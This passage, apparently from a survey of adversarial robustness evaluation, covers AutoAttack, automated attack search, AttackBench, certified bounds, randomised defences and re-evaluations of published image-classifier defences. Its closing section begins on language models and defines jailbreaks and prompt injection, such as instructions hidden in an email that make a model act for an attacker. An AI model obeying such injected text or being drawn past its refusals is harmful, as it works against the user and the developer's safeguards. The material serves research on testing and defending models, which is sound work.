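AutoAttack fixes the list of attacks in advance, so that evaluators don't have to tune anything. Its standard version runs four:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, untargeted, for one run of 100 steps;
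- Auto-PGD with a targeted version of the DLR loss, for nine target classes;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest successful change, for nine target classes;
- Square Attack, which makes up to 5,000 queries and uses no gradients.

Nine targets cover every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but only nine of the 999 on ImageNet. Croce and Hein chose the targeted version of FAB partly to save computation, since the untargeted version computes the gradient of every class score at every step.

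The targeted loss for a class $t$ is

$$\frac{z_t-z_y}{z_{(1)}-\tfrac{1}{2}\big(z_{(3)}+z_{(4)}\big)}$$

where $z_{(1)}$ is the highest score, $z_{(3)}$ the third highest and so on. The ordinary DLR denominator would not work here. If the true class has the highest score and the target the third highest, the numerator is exactly minus the denominator and the loss is stuck at −1. Adding the fourth score to the denominator prevents this.

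Square Attack changes randomly placed square patches of the image and keeps a change if it improves the loss. It needs only the model's scores, while the other three attacks rely on gradients and could all fail on a model with masked gradients. Square Attack is usually weaker on models with useful gradients, as the first row below shows, but it fails for different reasons.

| Model | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB, targeted | Square Attack | Worst result per image |
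|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Bilateral adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 69.62% | 29.73% | 29.10% | 66.77% | 26.93% |
| k-winners-take-all, CIFAR-10 | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| Adversarial training, MNIST | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% |
| Neural level sets, MNIST | 99.10% | 94.16% | 95.26% | 90.86% | 90.85% |

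The last column counts an image as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds on it. For the bilateral model, its value is 2.17 points below that of the best single attack, FAB, so of the 10,000 test images, FAB missed 217 that another attack broke. In the other rows, the difference is between 0.01 and 1.94 points.

Choosing the wrong single attack would have been a much larger mistake. On the k-winners-take-all network, FAB found no adversarial examples, while Square Attack reduced accuracy from 79.28% to 20.44%. The targeted version of Auto-PGD was the most reliable of the four. Across 49 models, it was never more than 12 points behind the best of the others, whereas each of the other three was at least 59 points behind on some model. But an evaluator can't know beforehand which attack will fail, so it makes sense to run all four.

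### Searching for attacks automatically

AutoAttack runs the same four attacks whatever the defence. Yao and colleagues built a tool, Adaptive AutoAttack, that chooses attacks for the model it is given:

1. It looks for a version of the model that is easier to attack. It tries removing layers and replacing components that have no useful gradient with smooth approximations, and tests each change with Auto-PGD.
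2. It tries 64 attack settings on 100 images. A statistical model of the earlier results proposes which settings to try next.
3. It keeps the best 16 settings and tests them on 200 images, then keeps the best four and tests them on 400, which leaves one winner.
4. It removes the images that the winner breaks and repeats steps 2 and 3 on the rest, until it has a sequence of three attacks.

In step 4, each new attack has to succeed on images where the earlier ones failed. An attack that succeeds on 30% of all images adds nothing if earlier attacks already succeeded on those images.

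The evaluator can tune the attacks on the test images without biasing the result. An adversarial example for a deterministic model is valid however the evaluator found it, whereas tuning a classifier on its test set would make the classifier look better than it is. The tool still checks each example on the original model, because an input that fools the simplified version may not fool the original.

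Yao and colleagues tested 24 defences. The last column below gives the result when they allowed a longer search.

| Defence | AutoAttack | Adaptive AutoAttack | Longer search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 60.04% | 60.01% | |
| The same network with random rotation of the input | 49.53% | 41.99% | |
| Feature scattering | 36.74% | 37.11% | |
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training, budget 4/255 | 64.91% | 63.56% | 17.70% |
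| Confidence-calibrated training | 77.64% | 39.54% | 26.87% |

The new tool changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points on five leading RobustBench models, including the one in the first row. All five rely on improved adversarial training rather than a new kind of component. The small change is some evidence that AutoAttack comes close to the worst case for such models, though the winning attacks were all variations of Auto-PGD and may miss the same adversarial examples. The tool helped most with defences that hide gradients, add randomness or reject suspicious inputs.

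The last two rows show that an automated search can stop too soon. When Yao and colleagues applied their usual limit of 3 seconds per image for each attack, the k-winners-take-all network kept 63.56% accuracy. This was close to AutoAttack's figure, so an evaluator might have taken it as confirmed. With a limit of 30 seconds, the search chose NES, which estimates gradients from many queries, and accuracy fell to 17.70%. NES had been in the search space from the start, but the shorter limit ruled it out. The longer attack took 38 hours on the test set.

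For confidence-calibrated training, the longer search used eight attacks in sequence instead of three. The defence's developers had designed their own attack against it, which gave 36.9%, or 31.6% with gradient-free attacks added. The automatic search did not match this result with three attacks but beat it with eight.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented 13 published defences, found that no single strategy would have worked on all of them, and concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Yao and colleagues' results count against the strong form of that conclusion, since their tool found effective attacks on several defences without expert help, but it did so by recombining techniques that experts had already invented. When Yao and colleagues removed one of these techniques, NES, from the search space, the tool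 reduced another k-winners-take-all network's accuracy to 2.31%, compared with the 0.16% that NES achieves. They describe their search space as inherently incomplete and expect experts to go on designing new kinds of attack.

### AttackBench: comparing attacks at equal cost

An evaluator choosing a short list of attacks needs to know which ones are strong for the computation they use. Published comparisons often don't show this, because they give one attack more steps, restarts or tuning than another. In AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues allow every attack 2,000 passes through the model per image, counting forward and backward passes separately, which is enough for 1,000 ordinary gradient steps. Passes used for restarts or self-tuning count towards the same limit.

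They measure strength at all perturbation budgets together. As the budget $\epsilon$ grows, accuracy under an attack falls, and a stronger attack makes it fall sooner. The area under this curve is

$$A_i=\int_0^{\epsilon_0}\rho_i(\epsilon)\,d\epsilon$$

where $\rho_i(\epsilon)$ is the robust accuracy under attack $i$. To get a reference, they take the smallest perturbation that any attack found for each image and draw the curve for these combined results. Its area is $A_*$, and $\epsilon_0$ is the budget at which it reaches zero. With clean accuracy $\rho$, the optimality of attack $i$ is

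$$\xi_i=\frac{\rho\,\epsilon_0-A_i}{\rho\,\epsilon_0-A_*}$$

This is 1 if the attack matches the combined best on every image and 0 if it finds nothing within $\epsilon_0$.

Suppose the smallest perturbations that any attack found for five images are 3, 5, 9, 12 and 20 brightness levels, and the clean accuracy is 100%. Then $\epsilon_0$ is 20. The area under an accuracy curve equals the average distance, with any distance above $\epsilon_0$ counted as $\epsilon_0$, so $A_*$ is 9.8. An attack that finds distances of 4, 5, 12, 12 and 30 has an area of 10.6. Its optimality is $(20-10.6)/(20-9.8)\approx 0.92$.

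The reference is only the best result so far. Suppose a weak attack finds distances of 6, 10, 18, 24 and 40 for the same images. Its optimality is 0.51 against the combined best above, but it would be 1 if this were the only attack in the benchmark, because the attack would then set the reference. A set of attacks that all miss the same adversarial examples can likewise all have high optimality. Adding a better attack changes the reference and lowers the other attacks' optimality, and Cinà and colleagues designed the leaderboard to recalculate every value when this happens.

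They ran all 102 implementations on five CIFAR-10 models and 35 of them on four ImageNet models. For $L_\infty$ budgets on CIFAR-10, targeted Auto-PGD came first with an average optimality of 97.6%, just ahead of the untargeted version at 97.5%. The single-step attack FGSM reached 62.9%. No attack that came first under any norm used a fixed step size. No attack reached 100%, so even the best missed smaller perturbations that another attack found.

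Different implementations of the same attack could be further apart than different attacks:

| Auto-PGD on | Higher optimality | Lower optimality | Difference in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $L_1$ | 90.9% (original code) | 26% (ART) | one start or five |
| ImageNet, $L_2$ | 95.9% (AdvLib) | 36.2% (original code) | DLR or cross-entropy |
| ImageNet, $L_\infty$ | 97.0% (AdvLib) | 39.1% (original code) | DLR or cross-entropy |

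The restarts in the first row are a fault only under AttackBench's rules. Auto-PGD works at a fixed perturbation budget, so the benchmark runs it repeatedly to find the smallest budget at which it succeeds. The ART library's version starts five times by default, which uses up the 2,000 passes before the search reaches small budgets. In an ordinary evaluation at 8/255 with no limit on passes, five starts would be at least as good as one. The other two rows show that the original code is not always the safest choice, although Cinà and colleagues did not test whether the loss alone caused the gap.

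Some of the programming errors made attacks crash, as one library's version of DeepFool did on certain class labels. A crash is easy to notice, but an attack that runs normally with an unsuitable default can make a model look robust.

In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) report that only a few attacks in the same experiments were consistently strong, and they advise evaluators to audit an implementation before relying on it. The EU's AI Act sets robustness requirements for high-risk systems, and they warn that a certification based on a faulty attack may be invalid. They add no new measurements, so their advice rests on the same nine image classifiers. The benchmark also leaves out gradient-free attacks such as Square Attack, which was the strongest of AutoAttack's components on every MNIST model that Croce and Hein tested.

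### When a certificate ends the search

Only a proof can show that no further attack, including one not yet invented, will help. The certified share of images is a lower bound on robust accuracy and the accuracy under attack is an upper bound, so the search is finished when the two are equal. An evaluator can also check each image separately and keep attacking only those with neither a certificate nor an adversarial example.

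Croce and Hein give an example where accuracy under attack is close to the certified lower bound. The developers of an MNIST network had reported 96.38% accuracy under their own attack at a budget of 0.3, and AutoAttack lowered this to 93.96%. The network's certified accuracy is 93.32%, so no attack at that budget can lower the figure by more than another 0.64 points, or 64 of the 10,000 digits.

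Exact solvers can find the true robust accuracy of small networks. On the network that Tjeng and colleagues trained for a budget of 0.4, PGD overstated robust accuracy by almost 10 points. They also tested networks on which the solver sometimes failed to finish within its limit of 20 minutes per image. The figures below are converted from error rates.

| Network and budget | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy after adding the solver's examples | Certified accuracy |
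|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, trained for certification, 0.1 | 97.38% | 97.27% | 97.26% |
| MNIST, adversarially trained, 0.1 | 95.90% | 95.79% | 92.79% |
| MNIST, trained with a different certificate, 0.1 | 88.49% | 85.64% | 69.19% |
| CIFAR-10, trained for certification, 2/255 | 51.77% | 50.16% | 49.80% |
| CIFAR-10, larger network trained for certification, 8/255 | 23.48% | 22.71% | 22.40% |

In the first row, only one digit remains undecided. In the third row, PGD missed between 2.85% and 19.3% of all the digits.

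Solving time depends more on how many ReLUs the solver has to consider in both states, on and off, than on the size of the network. The adversarially trained MNIST network had an average of 546 such units per digit and took 136 seconds per digit to solve, while a network with the same design trained for certification had 121 and took 3.5 seconds. This explains how Tjeng and colleagues could handle the network in the last row, which has 107,496 units. But that network classifies only 27% of clean images correctly, so the tight bounds apply to a model that few people would want to use.

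Faster methods are inexact. Interval bound propagation passes a range of possible values through each layer instead of a single value, which takes about as much computation as two forward passes. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* used it to train a CIFAR-10 network with a certified accuracy of 32.04% for perturbations of up to 8/255. On ImageNet scaled down to 64 by 64 pixels, certified accuracy was 6.13% for perturbations of up to only 1/255.

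Those figures date from 2018, but two results from earlier sections suggest that large models remain a problem. Froese and colleagues published a hardness proof in 2025, and in 2026 interval bounds certified no documents for a Mamba text classifier. For most models of practical size, the evaluator therefore has to stop without a proof and report an upper bound.

### Chance errors in randomised defences

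Keeping the worst result per input is safe only if the model gives the same answer each time. A randomised defence may misclassify an image by chance, and the evaluator may then count this as a successful attack. If the chance of an error is $q$ on each try and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one error in $n$ tries is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If a model misclassifies an unchanged image with an independent probability of $q=1\%$ on each try, the chance of at least one error is 63% after 100 tries and almost 100% after the 5,000 queries of Square Attack. The model would appear to have no robustness even if the evaluator submitted the unchanged image every time. So the rule that attacks can only overstate robustness no longer holds.

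The repair is to define success by an average. Let $f_t$ be the model's prediction when its random choices are $t$. The robust accuracy of a randomised model is then

$$\mathrm{RA}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\;\Pr_t\big[f_t(x_i+\delta)=y_i\big]$$

The attacker has to choose the perturbation before the model makes its random choices. During the attack, Expectation over Transformation averages the gradient over many draws of those choices. Afterwards, the evaluator averages the model's accuracy over many draws for each perturbation.

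The evaluator should also use new draws for the final measurement. Suppose an attack produces 100 perturbations of one image, and each fools the model 10% of the time. If the evaluator tests each perturbation five times and keeps the one with the most errors, there is a 58% chance that it fooled the model in at least three of its five tests, a measured success rate of at least 60%. Testing the chosen perturbation on new draws would give about 10%.

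Croce and Hein adapted AutoAttack to randomised models. Their version of Auto-PGD averages 20 gradients per step, and their version of Square Attack accepts a change only if the loss improves on average over 20 passes. They left out FAB because it stops close to the decision boundary, where a small random variation can undo the attack. For each image, they took the attack with the best average over five runs. On one defence, this gave a robust accuracy of 45.56%, compared with 48.81% for the best single attack. If they used the same five runs to choose the attack and to measure it, part of that difference could be due to chance.

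Chance errors can also make a model look too robust. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) points out that AutoAttack usually stops attacking an image at the first misclassification. If that error happened by chance, the perturbation may be weak, and the model will probably classify the perturbed image correctly on a second test. On defences that transform the input at random, AutoAttack did much worse than a simple attack that averages gradients, and its mode for random models did worse than its standard mode.

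*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) traces a similar problem to the code of AutoAttack's random mode. The study looked at defences that use a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, to clean each image before classifying it. The defended models had higher accuracy under AutoAttack than under 20 steps of PGD with ten gradients averaged per step. After a correction to the code that selects the final adversarial example, the two attacks gave similar results.

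Another repair is to remove the randomness during evaluation. In *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2023) studied a classifier that adds random noise to its internal features 100 times and takes a vote. If no class gets enough votes, it rejects the image. They note that even a clean image would eventually be rejected if submitted often enough, so for attacks with restarts they used the same noise vectors every time. This makes the model deterministic, so taking the worst result per image is valid again. Ten restarts then lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 54.61% to 54.57%. However, an attack can become specialised to the fixed vectors, so the evaluator should test its results on new noise vectors unless the deployed model will use the same ones.

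Fixing the randomness is also a good test of the attack, and Carlini and colleagues recommend it when a defence is supposed to work because it is random. If the attack still fails with the randomness fixed, the attack is probably faulty. If it succeeds, the evaluator can bring the randomness back gradually and check that the success rate falls.

Averaging assumes that the attacker gets one try, which isn't true of the persistent attackers in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023). If a system lets someone submit the same image 100 times and one error is enough for the attack to succeed, chance errors are real failures and the evaluator should count them. The fair figure is then the success rate within 100 tries, reported next to the same rate for the unchanged image so that readers can see how much the perturbation contributed.

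## Defences that lost their claimed robustness under fuller attacks

Since 2018, researchers have repeatedly tested published defences with stronger attacks than the developers used, and found much less robustness than the original papers reported. The main faults in the original evaluations were too few attack steps, an objective that did not match the attacker's goal, masked gradients, and an attack that ignored part of the defence.

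### Adversarial logit pairing

*Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) introduced a training method that makes a network give similar scores to the clean and attacked versions of an image. It reported state-of-the-art results on ImageNet, with 27.9% accuracy at a budget of 16/255, against 1.5% for ordinary adversarial training. The attack used in these tests targeted a single wrong class.

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tested the developers' released models. The released evaluation code ran PGD for 20 steps by default, and raising this to 100 lowered accuracy significantly. They then ran their own version of PGD until it converged or reached 1,000 steps. This targeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.6% and made the network output the attacker's chosen class for 98.6% of images. An untargeted attack, which is easier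 because any error counts as success, reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

The main fault in the original evaluation was that it ran the attack for too few steps. The defended network's loss was sometimes bumpier around images than an ordinary network's, and the attack needed more steps to converge. The training had slowed the attack, but at a perturbation limit of 16/255 the defended network and an undefended one both ended at roughly 0% accuracy.

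The developers accepted this result but said their own figures came from different, unreleased models. The 0.6% therefore applies to the released models, and outsiders could not check the 27.9%.

### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues studied nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Each paper claimed but did not prove that its defence was robust to attackers with full access to the model. Seven of the defences relied on masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues' new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly, within each paper's own perturbation budget. These attacks used between 100 and 10,000 gradient steps, but more steps alone would not have fixed most of the original attacks.

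Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each brightness value with a string of ones and zeros that records which thresholds the value exceeds. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change in brightness usually leaves the string unchanged, so ordinary gradients are useless to an attacker. The developers designed an attack for the encoded inputs and used seven steps of it in adversarial training. They reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, about 8/255.

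Athalye and colleagues reproduced the 80% accuracy with the developers' attack, but the original paper's own results gave reason to doubt that figure. Adversarial examples made on an ordinary adversarially trained network, without access to the defended one, had reduced the defended network's accuracy to 67%. An attack with full access should have reduced it at least as far. Athalye and colleagues used a smooth approximation of the encoding on the backward pass and lowered accuracy to 30%, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training gave without the encoding.

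The main problem was the training attack's poor gradients, rather than the seven training steps. The gradients made the attack weak, so the network learned to resist only a weak attack, and testing it with the same attack could not reveal this. A network with the encoding but no adversarial training had 50% accuracy under the developers' attack and 0% under the new one.

Four more of the defences failed for related reasons:

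| Defence | Original test | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image transformations, ImageNet | no successful attack with full access | over 60% | 0% | masked gradients and randomness |
| Random resizing and padding, ImageNet | attack on a small set of fixed random patterns | 32.8% | 0.0% | attack fitted to too few patterns |
| PixelDefend, CIFAR-10 | no attack through the whole defence | 46% | 9% | masked gradients |
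| Defense-GAN, MNIST | gradients through a long loop | over 95% on the strongest model | 55% | masked gradients |

"Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization", which proposed random resizing as a defence, dismissed an attack over more resizing patterns as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues ran such an attack by averaging gradients over random draws of the resizing. They counted it as successful on an image only if the model misclassified that image in all ten trials.

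Stochastic activation pruning randomly switches off units in the network. Its original evaluation used an attack with a single gradient step. A later attack that took many steps, averaged ten gradients at each one, and repaired a numerical fault reduced accuracy to 0%.

The remaining case of masked gradients was a detector based on the distances between an input and its nearest neighbours. Its developers did not present it as a defence, but all their attempts to evade it failed. Their attack included the detector's score in its loss, but gradient descent could not lower that score because the set of nearest neighbours changes as the input moves. Athalye and colleagues ignored the detector and made adversarial examples that the classifier misclassified with high confidence. The detector accepted 97% of them, compared with 98% of clean images.

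The two defences that kept their claimed accuracy were forms of adversarial training. One had a claimed accuracy of only 16% at a perturbation budget of 0.015, which its developers measured with a strong iterative attack.

### Thirteen defences, nearly all with adaptive attacks

An obvious remedy was for developers to design attacks against their own defences. Tramèr and colleagues report that the share of defences tested this way rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They re-evaluated 13 defences from leading conferences, and every one lost much of its claimed robustness.

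The table gives robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 at a budget of about 8/255, unless it states otherwise.

| Defence | Original result | What the new attack changed | New result | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble diversity, budget 0.01 | 48.4%, 10 steps | larger steps, 250 of them, then restarts and a second method | 0% | too few steps |
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | 50.0%, 20 to 40 steps | gradients averaged over 20,000 nearby points | 0.16% | masked gradients |
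| Error-correcting codes | 57% | removed unstable functions; nine targets, five restarts | under 5% | masked gradients |
| Max-Mahalanobis training loss | 24% with cross-entropy | aimed at each class's centre directly | under 0.5% | bad objective |
| *The Odds are Odd*, a detector | 71.4% of attacks detected | copied the scores of a clean image from another class | 0% detected | bad objective |
| Generative classifier | above 0% even at 25/255 | copied the internal features of another image | 1% | bad objective |
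| Asymmetrical adversarial training, two versions | 30% and 55% | a separate loss for each target class | 11% and 37% | bad objective |
| *Turning a Weakness into a Strength*, a detector | attack success of 8.5% or 32% at budget 0.1, depending on the loss | searched between the clean image and a confident error | 0%, none detected | bad objective and a code error |
| Mixup inference | about 57% | 50 steps through the full defence | 43.9% | attack not fitted to the defence |
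| ME-Net, without and with adversarial training | 35% and 50%, 200 steps | averaged 40 gradients per step | 15% and 32% | attack not fitted to the defence |
| EMPIR, an ensemble | 13.5% at budget 0.1, 40 steps | 100 steps on the average of the models' probabilities | 1.5% at 0.031 | attack not fitted to the defence |
| Sparse Fourier transform, MNIST | over 75% with 55 pixels changed | attacked the full defence | median of 14.8 pixels needed | attack not fitted to the defence |
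| Temporal dependency, speech recognition | attack sometimes failed even without a budget | rewrote the attack | 100% attack success | faulty attack |

Too few steps was the main fault only for ensemble diversity. Tramèr and colleagues improved the attack in stages:

| Change, each added to the last | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original attack | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
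| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three runs per image | 7% |
| An attack that follows the decision boundary | 5% |
| Repeats of that attack on the surviving images | 0% |

Running the attack beyond 250 steps gave no further gain, so it would have passed the doubling test at 10%. But all of the surviving images had adversarial examples, which the evaluators found only by using new starting points and a different method.

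Asymmetrical adversarial training appeared more robust than it was because its developers' attack optimised the wrong objective. The first version of the defence has a classifier and a separate detector for each class, and it accepts an image only if the detector for the predicted class gives a high enough score. The developers' attack first fooled the classifier and then raised the highest score among all the wrong-class detectors. If the classifier labelled a cat as a dog, the attack might raise the truck detector's score, and the dog detector would still reject the image. Tramèr and colleagues instead picked one target class and raised both the classifier's score and the detector's score for it, which reduced accuracy from 30% to 11%. They had at first expected the defence to withstand their attacks because its developers seemed to have done everything right.

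Mixup inference blends the input with other images and averages the scores. Its developers had tested it by running several attacks and averaging the finished perturbations, but if none of those attacks works, their average is unlikely to be much better. Tramèr and colleagues instead included the blending in every gradient step. Under their attack, the defended network's accuracy was 43.9%, only slightly above the 42.5% of the same network without the defence.

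The code error in the second detector was a missing sign function, so the developers' PGD used the raw gradient and its steps became tiny whenever the classifier was confident. The cross-entropy gradient could be as small as $10^{-5}$. This explains why their attack succeeded on 8.5% of images with cross-entropy but on over 32% with the margin loss, a much larger gap than usual.

The evaluation of error-correcting codes had a more visible warning sign. The defence's developers reported nearly 40% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.5, where no classifier can do better than guessing. They still cited the falling accuracy curve as evidence that the defence did not mask gradients.

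The 13 failures don't show how often defences fail in general, because Tramèr and colleagues chose papers that illustrated different ideas, which left out ordinary adversarial training. But they reported every defence they selected, and the developers of 12 of the 13 confirmed the results.

### Ensemble everything everywhere

Weak evaluations continued after 2020. The defence in "Ensemble everything everywhere" makes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and classifies them using several internal layers of one network. It combines the layers' scores with a rule called CrossMax, which shifts the scores so that no layer or class can dominate, then takes the third-highest layer score for each class. The paper claimed 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 at a perturbation budget of 8/255. It also showed that large perturbations aimed at a class looked like that class,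 as they often do with robust models.

*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* re-tested it in 2024, using models trained with the official code. The original attack found only 60% of the planted adversarial examples in the test of Zimmermann and colleagues, far below their pass mark of 95%. The re-evaluation then built up a stronger attack on 100 images:

| Attack, each line adding to the last | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
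|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack, for comparison | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Perturbations made on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps and draws, and a margin loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The largest single drop in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 came from replacing CrossMax with a simple average when generating the perturbations. The full model, which used CrossMax, still misclassified many of the resulting images. CrossMax was therefore masking gradients rather than providing most of the robustness. Randomness also hindered the attack. In a separate test, averaging more gradients per step strengthened the attack, up to about 100 gradients.

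The first version of this re-evaluation had a bug. The attack ran in several stages, and each stage measured the budget from the previous stage's output instead of the original image. Some perturbations were ten times larger than allowed, so the published accuracy was too low. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's developers, found the error. The corrected attack saves its final images to disk, and a separate script tests them on the original defence, which is a sensible precaution for any evaluation.

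### Diffusion-based purification

The evaluation of diffusion-based purification is still unsettled. These defences add random noise to an image before a diffusion model cleans it, in the hope that the adversarial perturbation disappears with the noise. The noise makes gradients unstable, and removing it can take several hundred steps. Computing an exact gradient requires backpropagating through every step, which takes a lot of memory.

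Early attacks therefore used approximations. Some treated the purifier as if it returned its input unchanged, and others computed gradients through a shortened process with fewer, longer steps. *ADBM* (2024) judged the existing adaptive tests of DiffPure, one of these defences, insufficient. Its own attack computes the full gradient by storing only some intermediate results and recalculating the rest when needed. It also uses many PGD steps and averages over many random draws at each step. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes two other re-evaluations that challenged the original estimates, and notes that researchers still disagree about how to treat randomness in these tests.

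These evaluations used attacks that were not fitted to the defence, and in some cases the defence masked gradients. Developers of newer purifiers have responded with stronger tests. *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification* (2024) notes that earlier purifiers already resisted AutoAttack and approximate gradients, so it uses PGD with averaged gradients as the hard case. *NADD* (2026) also uses this attack, with 20 draws per step. Twenty may be too few, since the attack on "Ensemble everything everywhere" benefited from about 100, but the number needed could differ between defences.

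Long attacks take so much computation that it is tempting to stop them early. *Keep It Real* (2025) attacked a weaker purifier with only nine diffusion steps, few enough to compute the full gradient. After 100 PGD steps on 64 images that were initially classified correctly, the estimated worst-case accuracy was 14.1%, or nine images. The experiment took two days on two data-centre chips. With so few images, the standard error is about 4 percentage points. The purifier also sometimes makes mistakes by chance, so 14.1% may be too low if a single error during the 100 steps was enough to count an image as broken.

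*Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) still lists memory limits and random instability as the main obstacles to evaluating purifiers. It offers a way to compute exact gradients with less memory and checks the results for chance errors. Until evaluators agree on such a method, robustness figures for different purifiers will be hard to compare.

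### A CIFAR-10 model that held

The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from Mądry's group lost very little accuracy to later attacks. In *cifar10 challenge*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) invited anyone to attack it with a budget of 8 brightness levels. At first they published the training code but kept the weights secret, so attackers had to build their examples on other models. The strongest attack on the leaderboard for this stage left the network with 63.39% accuracy. In December 2017 they released the weights and opened a second leaderboard for attacks with full access.

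| Attack with full access | Date | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One step, cross-entropy | December 2017 | 55.55% |
| PGD, 20 steps, margin loss | December 2017 | 47.76% |
| PGD, 20 steps, cross-entropy | December 2017 | 47.04% |
| PGD, 20 steps, ten restarts | August 2018 | 45.21% |
| Distributionally Adversarial Attack | August 2018 | 44.71% |

AutoAttack later reduced the figure to 44.04%, which is still the best known result on the RobustBench leaderboard. Later attacks therefore lowered the first 20-step result by only 3 points, 1.8 of which ordinary restarts alone account for. Releasing the weights made a much bigger difference, because the secret-weights leaderboard had overstated robustness by more than 16 points compared with a plain 20-step attack.

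The network has no random components or unusual layers to interfere with gradients, and Athalye and colleagues note that its developers had checked for all the common symptoms of gradient masking. No proof rules out a stronger attack, but many attempts to refute the claim have failed. The claim was also modest, since the network classifies 87.14% of clean images correctly and only about half of those remain correct under attack.

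### Leaderboards, released weights and the RobustBench warning

These failures changed how researchers test defences. Athalye and colleagues published a list of symptoms of masked gradients in 2018, and Carlini and colleagues published guidelines in 2019. AutoAttack provided a standard set of attacks in 2020. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues then used it to build RobustBench (2020), a public leaderboard.

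RobustBench accepts only models that AutoAttack can be expected to test properly. A model must have useful gradients, give the same output every time and run no optimisation loop when it classifies an image. Its developers must publish a paper and share the weights with the maintainers, who run AutoAttack. Without the weights, the maintainers may list the model temporarily but mark it as unverified. Anyone can submit a stronger attack, and a separate column gives each model's lowest accuracy under any attack.

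AutoAttack also prints a warning if Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowers accuracy more than 0.2 points below the gradient attacks' result. Croce and colleagues added this rule because of the k-winners-take-all network. Its developers had reported 52.4% robust accuracy, but AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50%, and Square Attack accounted for more than 10 points of the drop. Running Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of one lowered accuracy to 7.40%.

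The leaderboard now contains several models for which another attack beat AutoAttack:

| Model | AutoAttack | Best known | Better attack | Flagged as unreliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all | 18.50% | 7.40% | more restarts of Square Attack | yes |
| Stable neural ODE | 71.28% | 64.20% | examples made on the underlying network | yes |
| MeanSparse, largest model | 75.28% | 73.10% | Auto-PGD with an approximate derivative | no |
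| MeanSparse, second model | 72.08% | 68.94% | Auto-PGD with an approximate derivative | no |
| MixedNUTS | 70.08% | 69.71% | Adaptive AutoAttack | no |

The flag identified the two largest errors but missed the other three, as one would expect, because it works only when Square Attack succeeds where the gradient attacks fail.

The stable neural ODE defence adds a component to an existing network that has a robust accuracy of 66.56%. Under AutoAttack alone, the addition seemed to raise this by almost 5 points. Under a stronger attack, the combined model's robust accuracy is more than 2 points below the original network's.

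### How much the new practices helped

The standard tests work well for ordinary adversarial training. On several such models from RobustBench, an additional attack that targets one class after another lowered accuracy by at most 0.13 points. That attack resembles parts of AutoAttack, so it isn't an independent check, but the results agree much more closely than those for the models in the table above.

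Better habits have not been enough for defences with new components, as the 13 failures in 2020 show. Many of the developers had reused an attack designed for an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Checklists also depend on someone reading the results correctly, and the developers of the error-correcting codes defence misread theirs. "Ensemble everything everywhere" would have failed a planted-example test that had been available for two years.

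Developers can also overestimate robustness when they use standard attacks outside their intended range. RobustBench excludes randomised models, but "Ensemble everything everywhere" relied on AutoAttack to support its robustness claim for one. Tramèr and colleagues compared AutoAttack with their own attacks on four of the 13 defences, and AutoAttack only partly broke two that their attacks broke completely. They argue that for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. If every developer tests against the same attack, some defences will look robust only because they interfere with that attack.

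Released code and weights have probably helped the most, because they let other people do the testing. At the time of the 2018 study, developers had released complete source code for only four of the nine defences. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues could obtain code for all 13 defences they examined. On RobustBench, outside testing has changed which model ranks first. The largest MeanSparse model would lead the CIFAR-10 ranking with 75.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack alone, but a stronger attack lowers its score and puts it second, behind a model with 73.71%.

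## Attacks on language models

An attacker who targets a language model changes text instead of pixels, usually for one of two purposes. In a jailbreak, a user tries to get an answer that the developer trained the model to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that the model reads for a user, such as an email, so that the model acts for the attacker instead. Both attacks search for text that works, and the search can stop too early, as it can in an attack on an image classifier. Knowing when the search has finished is harder with a language model because text changes in discrete steps, the loss is only loosely related to harm, the model's replies vary at random, and another model usually judges whether the attack succeeded.

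### Searching over tokens

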